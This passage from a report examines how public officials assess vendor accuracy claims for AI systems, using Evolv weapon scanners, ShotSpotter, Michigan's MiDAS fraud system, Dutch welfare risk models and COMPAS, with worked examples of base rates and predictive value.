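Officials who cannot judge a claim may also be too sceptical. Machirori and Studman found that councils knew little about what had worked elsewhere, and that fear of a failed project made them reluctant to take risks with AI. The Open Contracting Partnership adds that cautious approval processes often hold up even low-risk projects. There is much less evidence of too much scepticism than of too much trust, because a council's failure to buy a good system leaves few records, whereas a bad purchase leaves a contract and perhaps some complaints.

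### What officials go by instead

An official who cannot evaluate a test result still has to choose, and price is the easiest thing to compare. Price is a good reason to choose or reject a product, but it is poor evidence of how well the product works. Four of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed described deciding against an AI system because it cost too much. GAO reports that the US Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for about $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have come to more than $500 million a year for the whole fleet. A low price can be just as persuasive. One official was enthusiastic about low-cost AI tools, including a pilot that had cost his city $5.

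Security is also familiar to officials, since IT departments were checking software for it long before they bought AI. All seven cities had standard contract terms for IT purchases, with requirements such as minimum standards of data security. A system can meet all these requirements and still give residents wrong answers. Several people in the city interviews wanted something comparable for performance, such as an outside body to vet and certify AI products.

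Buyers also look at who else uses a product. Participants in the DRCF workshops mentioned checking whether a vendor had other clients in the same sector. This is often sensible because a similar council that has used a chatbot for a year may know more about it than any benchmark could show. However, Machirori and Studman heard that vendors sometimes exaggerate how widely and successfully their products have been used, and get away with it because councils share so little information. Buyers could check such claims by phoning one of the named councils.

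Some officials may be reassured that a vendor is on a framework, the kind of approved list described earlier. But both buyers and suppliers told Machirori and Studman that frameworks give no obvious assurance about whether or how anyone has vetted the AI products on them.

Officials can get better information from colleagues in other governments. The GovAI Coalition, a network that shares templates and advice on AI purchases, launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 member agencies. Employees of smaller cities, who probably need the help most, were less likely to know about such networks.

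Colleagues can also share only what they remember or wrote down. GAO reviewed AI purchases at four agencies and found that none systematically recorded what it had learned. Veterans Affairs had tried SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, and dropped it in January 2023 after deciding that its improvement on existing tools did not justify the extra cost. The officials were right to compare the system with existing tools, but they did not document the lessons, even though the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

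Governments can also get help from outside experts. Some of the US cities paid consultants such as Gartner for market research and strategic advice, and others worked with university researchers, for example to evaluate a pilot. Nagitta and colleagues found that procurement staff in Kenya and Uganda depended heavily on consultants and on IT experts from other agencies. An expert who tests a product on the city's own cases can tell officials how often it makes mistakes, which they can't work out themselves. A consultant's description of the market can help the city draw up a list of vendors, but it doesn't include those error rates.

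A city with none of this help may have little besides the vendor's demonstration to judge by. Johnson and colleagues found that demonstrations shaped how cities thought about the benefits and harms of AI in general, so a demonstration can also influence which questions an official thinks to ask the next vendor.

### Do officials lack understanding or power?

Officials may understand that the evidence is poor but buy the system anyway because they cannot stop the purchase. If so, teaching them statistics would achieve very little.

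The city interviews offer a lot of support for this explanation. Vendors often cited intellectual property as a reason for leaving questions unanswered, both in solicitations and in vendor fact sheets, the standard forms that *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines. Officials noticed the missing answers, but many purchases went ahead anyway where reviewers had no power to refuse them. In many cities, staff wrote risk assessments that had no immediate consequence, and their colleagues could choose whether to act on them.

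An IT director whom Johnson and colleagues call Rebecca was in a much stronger position because her city council had adopted a policy that required an AI review as part of approving a purchase. When a vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary", which the policy defined as an unacceptable answer, she turned the product down. She saw the policy as leverage over colleagues as well as vendors, because the council had voted for it.

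Rebecca only had to notice that there was no performance figure to interpret, and have the authority to refuse. If the vendor had replied that its R-squared was 0.8, she would have faced the same question as Jennifer.

Review powers are not enough either. In Jennifer's city, every department has to request an IT review before it buys software. Her department had a formal opportunity to examine products and asked vendors for figures, but it still could not tell whether the figures were good.

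A lack of power best explains why officials went ahead with purchases after a vendor refused to answer their questions. When vendors did supply figures, the main problem seems to have been that officials didn't understand them. Johnson and colleagues did not count either kind of case, so we can't tell from their interviews which does more damage.

The two problems also make each other worse. Some of the people who spoke to Machirori and Studman described councils that had not known enough to put the right requirements into a tender or contract, and so could not later get out of a deal that was not working. A lack of power probably also discourages officials from learning, since an official whose objections never change a decision has little reason to learn about error rates.

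Even an official with a formal veto may find it hard to use. Machirori and Studman describe a market where a few large suppliers hold most of the power and councils feel pressure to save money and not be left behind. A council with only one realistic supplier has to weigh a weak performance figure against having no system.

Four officials in the city interviews had got round uncooperative vendors by producing their own performance figures. One city had bought a gunshot detection system whose vendor provided neither performance results nor advice on how to measure them. An IT analyst there and her colleagues developed their own measures and monitored the system themselves. Seven other interviewees thought vendors should do this kind of work. Whoever does it has to decide whether to count the shots the system missed, the fireworks it reported as gunfire, or both.

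## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

A gunshot detector can miss a shot or mistake a firework for one, and a single "accuracy" figure does not show how often it makes each mistake. The same is true of any system that searches for something.

Each case such a system checks falls into one of four groups. True positives are cases it rightly flags, and true negatives are cases it rightly leaves alone. False positives are cases it wrongly flags, and false negatives are cases it wrongly leaves alone. The standard measures combine these four counts in different ways.

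| Measure | Formula | What it tells a buyer of weapon scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (true positives + true negatives) ÷ all cases | How often the scanner is right about a visitor |
| Sensitivity | true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) | What share of the guns it catches |
| Specificity | true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives) | What share of unarmed visitors it lets through |
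| Positive predictive value | true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) | What share of its alarms are real |

Suppose 10,000 people walk through a scanner and 5 of them carry a gun. The scanner catches 95% of guns and wrongly flags 4% of everyone else, so its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 96%. On average, it flags 4.75 of the 5 people with guns and about 400 of the 9,995 without. Guards must therefore check about 405 alarms, of which about 5 are real, so the scanner's positive predictive value is 1.2%.

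A vendor could honestly advertise the scanner as 96% accurate, but an official could easily take that to mean that 96% of alarms indicate a gun. A scanner that never sounded an alarm would be more accurate, at 99.95%, because it would be right about all 9,995 unarmed visitors and wrong only about the 5 carrying guns.

### How the base rate and the alarm setting change the result

So many of the scanner's alarms in this example are false because few visitors carry guns. If more visitors carried them, a larger share of the same scanner's alarms would be correct.

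| People with guns, per 10,000 | Alarms | Real alarms | Positive predictive value | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 405 | 5 | 1.2% | 96.0% |
| 50 | 446 | 48 | 11% | 96.0% |
| 500 | 855 | 475 | 56% | 96.0% |
| 5,000 | 4,950 | 4,750 | 96% | 95.5% |

Accuracy barely changes across the table, while the share of alarms that are real rises from about one in a hundred to almost all. The last row resembles a laboratory test in which half the testers carry a weapon. A vendor could truthfully report from such a test that 96% of alarms were real, but a school that bought the scanner would find that almost none were. Officials can redo this calculation for their own building if they have the scanner's sensitivity and specificity and a rough base rate. The calculation is easier to follow with counts of people, as in the table, than with percentages.

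The operator can also adjust the scanner's sensitivity. Suppose a strict setting catches 99% of guns but flags 15% of unarmed visitors, while a relaxed one catches 80% and flags only 1%. With 5 guns among 10,000 visitors, the strict setting produces about 1,500 alarms and an accuracy of 85%. The relaxed setting produces about 104 alarms and an accuracy of 99%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would choose it even though it misses one gun in five.

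A head teacher is better placed than a statistician to decide how many bag searches are worth one extra gun found. To do so, they need the scanner's detection rate and false alarm rate at the same setting. A vendor might quote the 99% detection rate from the strict setting alongside the 1% false alarm rate from the relaxed setting, but the scanner can't achieve both at once.

### Which cases, what counted as correct, and for whom

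Even the full set of four measures depends on the test cases. A scanner that catches every gun but only 60% of knives would detect 96% of the weapons in a test with 90 guns and 10 knives, but 80% in a test with 50 of each. The false alarm rate also depends on what people carry, since testers with empty pockets will set off fewer false alarms than teenagers with laptops.

Somebody also has to establish the right answer for each case. This is easy in a controlled test, because the testers know who is carrying a weapon. In daily use, guards normally search only people who set off the alarm. They learn how many alarms were false, but they don't learn about a missed weapon unless it turns up some other way. A system can therefore have a good record partly because nobody noticed its misses.

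An average can also hide differences between groups. A false alarm rate of 4% could mean 2% for four-fifths of pupils and 12% for the remaining fifth, perhaps because they carry a particular kind of laptop. Over a 180-day school year, guards would stop a pupil in the larger group about 4 times and one in the smaller group about 22 times. If the groups differ by race or disability, as critics have argued of risk scores used in courts, the school may also have a legal problem.

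### Evolv's weapon scanners

Evolv Technology sells a walk-through scanner, Evolv Express, to schools, stadiums and hospitals. It uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of the objects people carry, and Evolv says that AI distinguishes weapons from harmless ones. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, Evolv claimed that Express would detect all weapons, ignore harmless belongings and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. The FTC counted the scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that Evolv also advertised screening up to 3,600 people an hour, nearly ten times the capacity of a conventional metal detector.

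In effect, Evolv promised both very high sensitivity and very high specificity. According to Gizmodo's summary, the FTC argued that buyers could not have both, because a low setting let too many weapons through and a high one set off too many false alarms.

The BBC's *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives* reports that the school board in Utica, New York, bought the scanners for 13 schools in March 2022, at a cost of $3.7 million. That October, a student stabbed a classmate at Utica's Proctor High School with a knife that the scanners had apparently missed. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC and more than nine according to the BBC. Education Week (2023) reports that the technology had failed to do the one thing officials expected of it.

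The superintendent, Brian Nolan, told the BBC that the district's investigation had found the system "was not designed to detect knives". But Evolv's press releases had listed knives among the weapons the system could find, and its home page had promised "Weapons-Free Zones". Officials who took "weapons" to include knives were giving the word its ordinary meaning. After the stabbing, Evolv changed the slogan to "Safe Zones" and later to "Safer Zones".

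The system does find some knives, so Nolan's eventual conclusion that it "truly, truly does not find knives" overstates the problem. NBC Chicago reports that scanners in Rockford, Illinois, found five knives but also repeatedly gave false alarms on things like laptops. In a 2022 test with 24 walk-throughs, the scanner missed 42% of large knives, so it caught more than half. With so few walk-throughs, the true miss rate could be well above or below 42%, but it is very unlikely to be zero or 100%.

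Officials who looked for independent evidence would have had trouble finding that result. The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner. WCNC Charlotte describes the center's confidential report, in which the scanner detected almost every gun but missed about four in ten knives. IPVM, a firm that analyses security equipment, compared that report with the public version and found that the public version omitted the knife results and all the results for micro-compact pistols. The testers had also used one of the scanner's highest sensitivity settings, so a school using a lower setting could expect it to miss more weapons.

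Evolv advertised this test as the work of a "fully independent third party". The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped design the experiment and had worked with the centre to remove negative information from the report. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which draws on more than 1,000 pages of documents, states that Evolv also paid for the testing. The public report left out the knife results, so even a buyer with a doctorate in statistics could not have learned about them by reading it.

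After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanners' sensitivity, which the FTC says led to a "50% false alarm rate." That could mean that half of all alarms were false or that half of the people scanned set off a false alarm. The FTC almost certainly means the second, because it presents the figure as a failure, and the first would be an excellent result for a scanner looking for something rare. Utica then replaced the high school's scanners with metal detectors and bag scanners, which take longer to pass through. It kept the Evolv scanners in its other 12 schools because, Nolan said, it could not afford to replace them.

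#### The New York subway pilot

New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. CBS News quotes Mayor Eric Adams predicting at the launch that every turnstile would eventually be able to detect whether someone was carrying a gun. Evolv's chief executive had said the subway was not a good place to use them, so the buyer seems to have expected more than the vendor did.

*AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*, an ABC News article, reports the results that police released in a four-sentence statement. Over 30 days, police carried out 2,749 scans at 20 stations and had 118 false positives, "a rate of 4.29%". They also found 12 knives and no guns. A student commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, used the same results to report a false positive rate of 90%.

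Both calculations are right. The police divided the 118 false alarms by all the scans, and the student divided them by the 130 alarms, counting one for each knife. A passenger with no weapon would want the first figure, which is roughly the chance of a pointless search. The second is more useful to an officer deciding whether to expect a weapon after an alarm. People call both figures the "false positive rate", so an official comparing two vendors has to ask what each one divided by.

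Neither figure includes missed weapons. Finding no guns is also weak evidence of how well the scanner detects them. If 5 in every 10,000 passengers carried a gun, there would be about a one in four chance that none of 2,749 people had one. Passengers could refuse the search, and those with guns had the best reason to, but the police did not say how many people refused. The pilot therefore gave the city a decent estimate of false alarms but almost no information about gun detection, even though gun detection was the reason for holding it. ArcaMax reports that Adams had already called it "very impressive" in late August, before the police released any figures. When the police released them, the city had not signed a contract with Evolv.

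#### What the FTC action changed

The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously in November 2024 to file a complaint against Evolv together with a settlement. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) summarises the main allegation, which was that Evolv's Express scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false positives rose as high as 50% at settings that detected them more reliably. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and because the case settled, no court ruled on how well the scanner works.

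The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), which a federal magistrate judge signed on 5 December, bars Evolv from making claims about weapon detection, false alarms, labour costs or test results unless it has reliable evidence for them. Evolv paid no fine and did not have to return any money, but it had to give some school customers 60 days to cancel their contracts.

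That right covered only schools that had bought scanners between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, so it did not cover Utica, whose board bought its scanners in March 2022. The order also excluded any district that had bought 15 or more units or had first run a pilot of at least 30 days. Presumably the reasoning for the pilot exclusion was that a school with a month's experience knew what it was buying. Guards would notice false alarms on the first morning of a pilot, but they would learn much less about missed knives, because few pupils bring one and nobody sees the ones that get through.

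In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*, Evolv says the FTC did not challenge the product's "core efficacy", only past marketing language. That is hard to reconcile with an allegation that the scanner failed to detect guns and knives reliably. Still, the order restricts what Evolv can claim and leaves it free to sell the scanner.

Evolv gained 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026, some of them in education, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026). In June, its bag scanner joined Express on the federal list of qualified anti-terrorism technologies, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026). That status gives a vendor some legal protection after a terrorist attack. It does not indicate how many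 knives the scanners will miss, though a school official could easily mistake it for an accuracy rating.

### ShotSpotter's 97%

ShotSpotter uses a network of microphones to detect gunfire in the street. Software picks out possible gunshots and estimates where they came from, then employees of the vendor, SoundThinking, listen to the recordings and decide whether to alert the police. The company has advertised "a 97% accuracy rate, including a 0.5% false positive rate" on its ShotSpotter website.

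Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, confirms these figures and explains where they come from. Police can report suspected errors to SoundThinking, which reviews each incident and decides whether there was an error. Every alert that nobody reports counts as correct. By this method, the system was 97.63% accurate in 2022, when it sent 270,367 alerts, and 0.36% of results were false positives.

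Edgeworth checked that the company's records were consistent and its arithmetic was right, but not whether anyone had fired a gun. It also tested whether some police departments were lowering the error rate by rarely reporting mistakes. Leaving out the departments that reported least lowered the accuracy by less than one percentage point, and so did assuming that they had reported as often as a department at the tenth percentile. But this test only compares departments with one another, so it would not reveal a problem if nearly all of them failed to report most false alerts. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022) make the same basic objection, that errors police don't report never enter the company's figures.

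Police have little reason to report a false alert. Officers who find nothing at the scene can close the incident and move on. New York's contract gave them even less reason, because the city earned a credit if ShotSpotter missed too many shootings but not if it sent too many false alerts.

#### A performance target without false positives

The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight*, from June 2024, sets out how the contract measured performance:

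alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed as other noises)

ShotSpotter's target was 90%. The formula resembles the one for sensitivity but counts every alert as a real shooting, so false alerts raise the score. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts, missed 25 shootings and wrongly dismissed 5, which gives 105 ÷ 135, or 78%. If it had sent another 165 alerts that month, all of them false, it would have scored 270 ÷ 300 and met the target. There is no evidence that the company did this.

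Counting only confirmed shootings gives a very different result. In the months the auditors sampled, police confirmed at most 20% of alerts as shootings. If the share was 20% in Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter detected about 21 confirmed shootings there and missed 30, a sensitivity of roughly 41%. This is only a rough illustration of how much the choice of formula matters, because the 20% is an assumption and that month was ShotSpotter's worst of the year in Manhattan.

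In a letter replying to the audit, SoundThinking (2024) calls the contract's target a "90% accuracy rate". The website uses the same term for its 97% figure. The two figures measure different things, and neither is accuracy as statisticians define it. An official who saw both might think the city had negotiated a slightly lower version of the same guarantee.

The citywide and national averages also hid local differences. ShotSpotter missed the 90% target in Manhattan in 30 of the 41 months from August 2019 to December 2022. The company blamed noise, dense building and the type of construction in Harlem. By the first half of 2023, it was above 90% in all five boroughs.

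#### What the auditors found

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Police recorded no outcome for 8,346 of them. Responses to 4,556 alerts produced evidence of a gun-related crime, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. Some officers had also begun to treat frequent alerts in an area as part of their grounds for stopping people there, so false alerts could affect residents even when no officer was responding to one.

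Chicago got its $33 million contract by piggybacking on Louisville's. It extended the contract in December 2020, eight months before the Inspector General published these figures. At the time of the extension, officials had the vendor's accuracy rate but no published analysis of this kind from their own city's data.

In New York, the Comptroller's auditors examined eight months of alerts from 2022 and 2023 and found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% as shootings. They broke down the 940 alerts of June 2023 in more detail:

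| Outcome at the scene | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed shooting | 122 | 13% |
| Unconfirmed, with no evidence either way | 771 | 82% |
| Unfounded, such as firecrackers | 47 | 5% |

SoundThinking replied that "the absence of evidence of a shooting isn't evidence of absence". Police may find no casings because the gun was a revolver, which doesn't eject them, because the shooter fired from a car and drove off with them, or because someone picked them up. Witnesses may refuse to talk, and many shots hit nobody. The company also supplied recordings of unconfirmed alerts in which, it says, anyone can hear gunfire. Since the company chose the recordings, they can show that some unconfirmed alerts are real, but not how many.

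The company is right about the logic. The positive predictive value for June 2023 was between 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, and 95%, if every one was real. The police records cannot narrow that range much. The advertised rate in effect treats all the unconfirmed alerts as real, while many critics treat them all as false. In a later press release, *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal*, New York City Comptroller Brad Lander spoke of alerts sending police out to "car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87 percent of the time", although his own auditors had found that only 5% were known to be false.

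But even 5% is ten times the advertised false positive rate. A rate of 0.36% on about 270,000 alerts would mean SoundThinking recorded roughly 970 false positives across all its customers in 2022. New York's police alone counted 47 in June 2023. Fireworks are common in June, and officers can misjudge a scene, but we would expect such a gap if police report only some of the false alerts they find.

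SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* argues that police would stop relying on ShotSpotter if it kept sending them on dead-end calls. This is weak evidence, because Chicago's police orders require an immediate dispatch to every alert, whatever officers think of it. A controlled test would be much better evidence. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks at times unknown to the company's reviewers, then count every kind of error directly.

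#### Accurate or useful?

Neither a high nor a low accuracy figure would show whether ShotSpotter is worth the money. Chicago's deputy inspector general made this distinction in the Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021), saying the study was "not about technological accuracy, it's about operational value".

New York's records allow a rough estimate of that value. Of the 122 confirmed shootings in June 2023, 33 had no matching emergency call, so the police might never have known about them without ShotSpotter. Officers spent about 427 hours that month on unconfirmed and unfounded alerts, or about 13 hours for each of those 33 shootings, and twice that if two officers attended each time. Police also reached ShotSpotter alerts 1 minute 38 seconds faster than outdoor shootings reported by phone. Publicly available data showed a five-minute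 gain, but that figure compared ShotSpotter with emergency calls of many kinds.

Some police chiefs would spend 13 hours of officers' time to learn of a shooting, while others would rather have the officers on patrol. The auditors advised New York's police department to evaluate ShotSpotter more fully before renewing the contract. The department rejected that advice, arguing that losing ShotSpotter could endanger the public. Lander's office later returned the renewal unregistered on procedural grounds, because the Comptroller has no power to refuse a contract over how well the product works.

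## What did audits find in welfare and criminal justice?

People can lose their income or stay in jail when a system that screens benefit claims or scores defendants is wrong, whereas a gunshot detector's error usually means a wasted trip for police officers. Auditors, judges and journalists have examined several welfare and criminal justice systems closely enough to show what went wrong, and sometimes what officials knew. In most of these cases, a misread performance figure was not the main cause of the harm.

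### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency replaced a 30-year-old mainframe with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The goals included better customer service and more accurate data, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). In August 2015 officials still credited the system with saving money and rooting out fraud, as Michigan Public reported in *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015).

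MiDAS compared the wages that employers had paid with what claimants had told the agency. When the two differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they had chosen electronic messages and 14 if they used paper. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, the system recorded a finding of deliberate fraud if no answer arrived in time. Claimants who did answer could get the same finding by ticking certain multiple-choice options, even if they also wrote that they had not meant to give false information. The system then demanded the money back with a penalty. If the claimant didn't pay, it could intercept tax refunds, and the agency could then garnish wages.

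One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, did not answer a questionnaire from the agency. She said she had never noticed it, though she admitted that she sometimes deleted the agency's emails. The agency billed her for $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty.

The court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, or logic trees, which the agency wrote and the vendor, FAST Enterprises, turned into code. The case is still relevant because a government bought an automated system and then had to judge whether its output was right.

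#### What the 93% measures

In the first state review, staff re-examined 22,427 of the fraud findings and overturned 20,965, or 93%, according to the Associated Press (2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's final count covers more cases and gives a lower reversal rate (*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Share overturned |
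|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

If the first batch is part of the 40,195, reviewers overturned about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings, so the well-known 93% comes from the batch with the higher reversal rate. The count also leaves out 4,955 cases already resolved through appeals.

Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, not of all claims. In terms of the weapon scanner example, MiDAS had a positive predictive value of about 7% in the first batch and 15% among all computer-only cases. Neither figure measures how much real fraud MiDAS missed.

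In most of the reversals, the agency concluded that people had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat, so the 93% also doesn't mean that 93% of the accused had received the right amount of money. MiDAS was often right about the overpayment, but the agency used it to identify fraud even though the system had no way to establish intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake.

Michigan's investigators did better than the computer alone, but they still made many errors. They may have handled different cases, and they could use the same logic trees as the computer. Reviewers overturned 47.5% of the first 14,454 fraud determinations they checked that had some staff involvement, and the agency's averaging of quarterly wages played a part in 72% of those reversals (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*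 (2017)).

Averaging creates false accusations when someone works for only part of a quarter. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks, lose the job, and claim benefits for the other eight. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 in every week of unemployment despite reporting everything correctly.

#### What the agency knew

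Before building the system, the state paid a consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, for advice. CSG helped write the solicitation and later managed the project. It suggested that MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency let the computer decide. Some of CSG's other advice was less careful. It told the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and recommended spreading a claimant's earnings over time when the employer didn't respond and the claimant had no credible records.

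Stephen Geskey, a lawyer at the agency, testified that he recommended against using the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* notes that it is unclear which director he told. Geskey was a defendant, so he had an interest in recalling that he objected.

Warnings also came from outside the agency. In April 2014 an administrative law judge threw out a fraud finding against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker who had accurately reported quitting his job, and blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprinted Detroit Free Press investigation, describes a series of similar decisions that year. Some records from the old mainframe had apparently not been transferred to MiDAS,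 and it could not read documents that staff had scanned into a separate filing system. The agency let the computer keep making fraud findings until August 2015, about 16 months after the Kester decision.

At some point Geskey and Clay Tierney, who led the project, looked into a complaint that the system tended to treat all overpayments as fraud. Tierney testified that they "did not find that to be the case". The court opinion doesn't describe how they checked. Their conclusion is the clearest misreading in the record, because reviewers later overturned so many of the system's findings for treating overpayments as fraud.

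Other information could have misled officials too. CSG's two reports from 2014 mostly praised gains in efficiency, which a system can achieve by accusing people without investigating them. The fund that held penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Either catching more fraud or accusing more innocent people could have produced that growth. Sharon Moffet-Massey, the director from April 2014, said she was unaware of any problems and that the system "did what we thought it was to do". She switched off automatic fraud findings after her staff told her there were too many.

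Appeal results could have been used to check the computer's fraud findings. Michigan's auditor general found that judges had affirmed only 8% of the findings appealed to them, as reported in The Hill's *Levin demands review of alleged fraud in Michigan's jobless benefits program*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so that sample exaggerates the error rate, but 8% is low enough to justify checking a few hundred cases in which nobody had appealed. The auditor general published the figure in February 2016, six months after the agency had stopped the computerized findings.

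Most of this was a failure of design and of will, so a course in statistics for the agency's buyers would probably have changed very little. The agency chose to treat a failure to respond as guilt, rejected advice to keep a human in the decision, and earned money from the result. It was also a legal failure. Federal officials concluded in November 2015 that automatic fraud findings broke federal rules, but an appeals court held in 2023 that the supervisors were not personally liable, because the plaintiffs had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)). Claimants eventually won a $20 million settlement, after a wait that the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) put at nearly nine years.

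### Welfare risk scores in the Netherlands

Rotterdam used a different kind of system, a model trained on the city's past investigations. It gave each of about 30,000 welfare recipients a risk score, which officials considered when choosing whom to investigate. The consultancy Accenture built the first version and promoted it as a source of unbiased decisions. The city took over development in 2018.

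Rotterdam's Court of Audit, which checks the city's work for the council, examined how the city managed the model's risks but did not produce an error rate (Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *Gekleurde technologie* (2021)). One of its warnings was that the model could treat ethnic groups differently without knowing anyone's ethnic background, because it used proxies such as poor literacy, which is more common among some groups of immigrants. Members of the Dutch parliament took up that warning in questions to the government (Tweede Kamer (2021)). The auditors also found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, so they could not challenge it.

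City officials said they had looked critically at whether each variable was useful and non-discriminatory. The auditors found that the city had not recorded those checks properly, as the minister's reply to Tweede Kamer members acknowledged. Without good records, nobody can now tell whether officials misread evidence of bias or never had any. The city paused the model in 2021 and accepted all of the auditors' recommendations. Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2* describes a second audit as considerably milder.

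Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and WIRED then ran the test that the auditors had not. They obtained the model and its training data, rebuilt the model, and studied the scores it gave to different groups of people. In a story carried on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, they concluded that the model was inaccurate and discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, told Lighthouse Reports (2023) that the model was essentially "random guessing".

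Higher scores for a group do not prove that the scores are wrong, since the group might really have more irregular claims. But the training data could not reliably show whether it did. If investigators had visited single mothers more often than other people, they would have found more mistakes among single mothers, and a model trained on the results would send investigators back to the same households. Mitchell's criticism is more damaging in one respect, because a model that barely beats chance has little benefit to weigh against its harms, whichever group it flags.

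Nissewaard, a smaller Dutch municipality, had a similar problem with a welfare algorithm run by the vendor Totta Data Lab. TNO, an outside Dutch research organisation, tested the program and found that it gave different results for the same input, and the municipality stopped using it, according to an answer to questions in the Tweede Kamer (2021). Officials didn't need any training to understand that result, since finding it only required running the same case twice.

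#### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look, using data such as income, assets, family composition and earlier claims (Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*). The city hoped it would flag fewer people than caseworkers did, find more real problems, and treat groups equally. The city tested the model for bias before using it on applicants. In the English case of Bridges, by contrast, judges ruled that a police force should have checked its face recognition for bias.

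The first version failed the test because it wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others as the model learned. This greatly reduced the gap on historical data.

In 2023 the city piloted the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications and found that it was still biased. It now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025) reports that the city scrapped the system because of the remaining bias. The pilot showed that Smart Check was neither fair nor effective, according to a French version of the reporters' story published by SKOS, a Swiss association for social assistance.

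The reweighting had worked on old cases, for the groups the developers had chosen to compare. New applicants differed from old ones, and correcting for nationality did not guarantee equal treatment of women. The groups in the pilot were also small, so some of the measured differences may have been due to chance. The city didn't need to find out, because the model found no more problem applications than its caseworkers did.

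Amsterdam's officials read their evidence correctly and stopped the project, after spending about €500,000. They could have stopped earlier for political reasons, because a council that represents welfare recipients had opposed the idea before the pilot began. The council argued that the city should not treat applicants as suspects, an objection that no level of accuracy could have resolved.

### COMPAS and two meanings of "fair"

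US courts and corrections departments use COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its developer, Northpointe (now Equivant), based the score on a questionnaire and the person's criminal record. Scores run from 1 to 10.

Northpointe did publish evidence for COMPAS in *Evaluating the Predictive Validity of the COMPAS Risk and Needs Assessment System* (Brennan, Dieterich and Ehret, 2009), which followed 2,328 people and reported results as an AUC ("area under the curve"). An AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. COMPAS's AUC was between 0.66 and 0.80, depending on the group and the type of offence, and was usually above 0.70.

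An AUC of 0.70 describes how well the score ranks people, though an official could easily read it as "right 70% of the time". It doesn't show how many of the people with high scores will reoffend, which depends on the base rate and on where the court sets the cutoff between low and high risk.

Some governments used COMPAS for years before checking it on their own cases, according to *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation by Angwin, Larson and colleagues for the news organisation ProPublica. New York State started a pilot with people on probation in 2001 but published no full evaluation until 2012, and that evaluation did not compare racial groups.

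ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime in the following two years. It counted everyone with a medium or high score as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended (base rate) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
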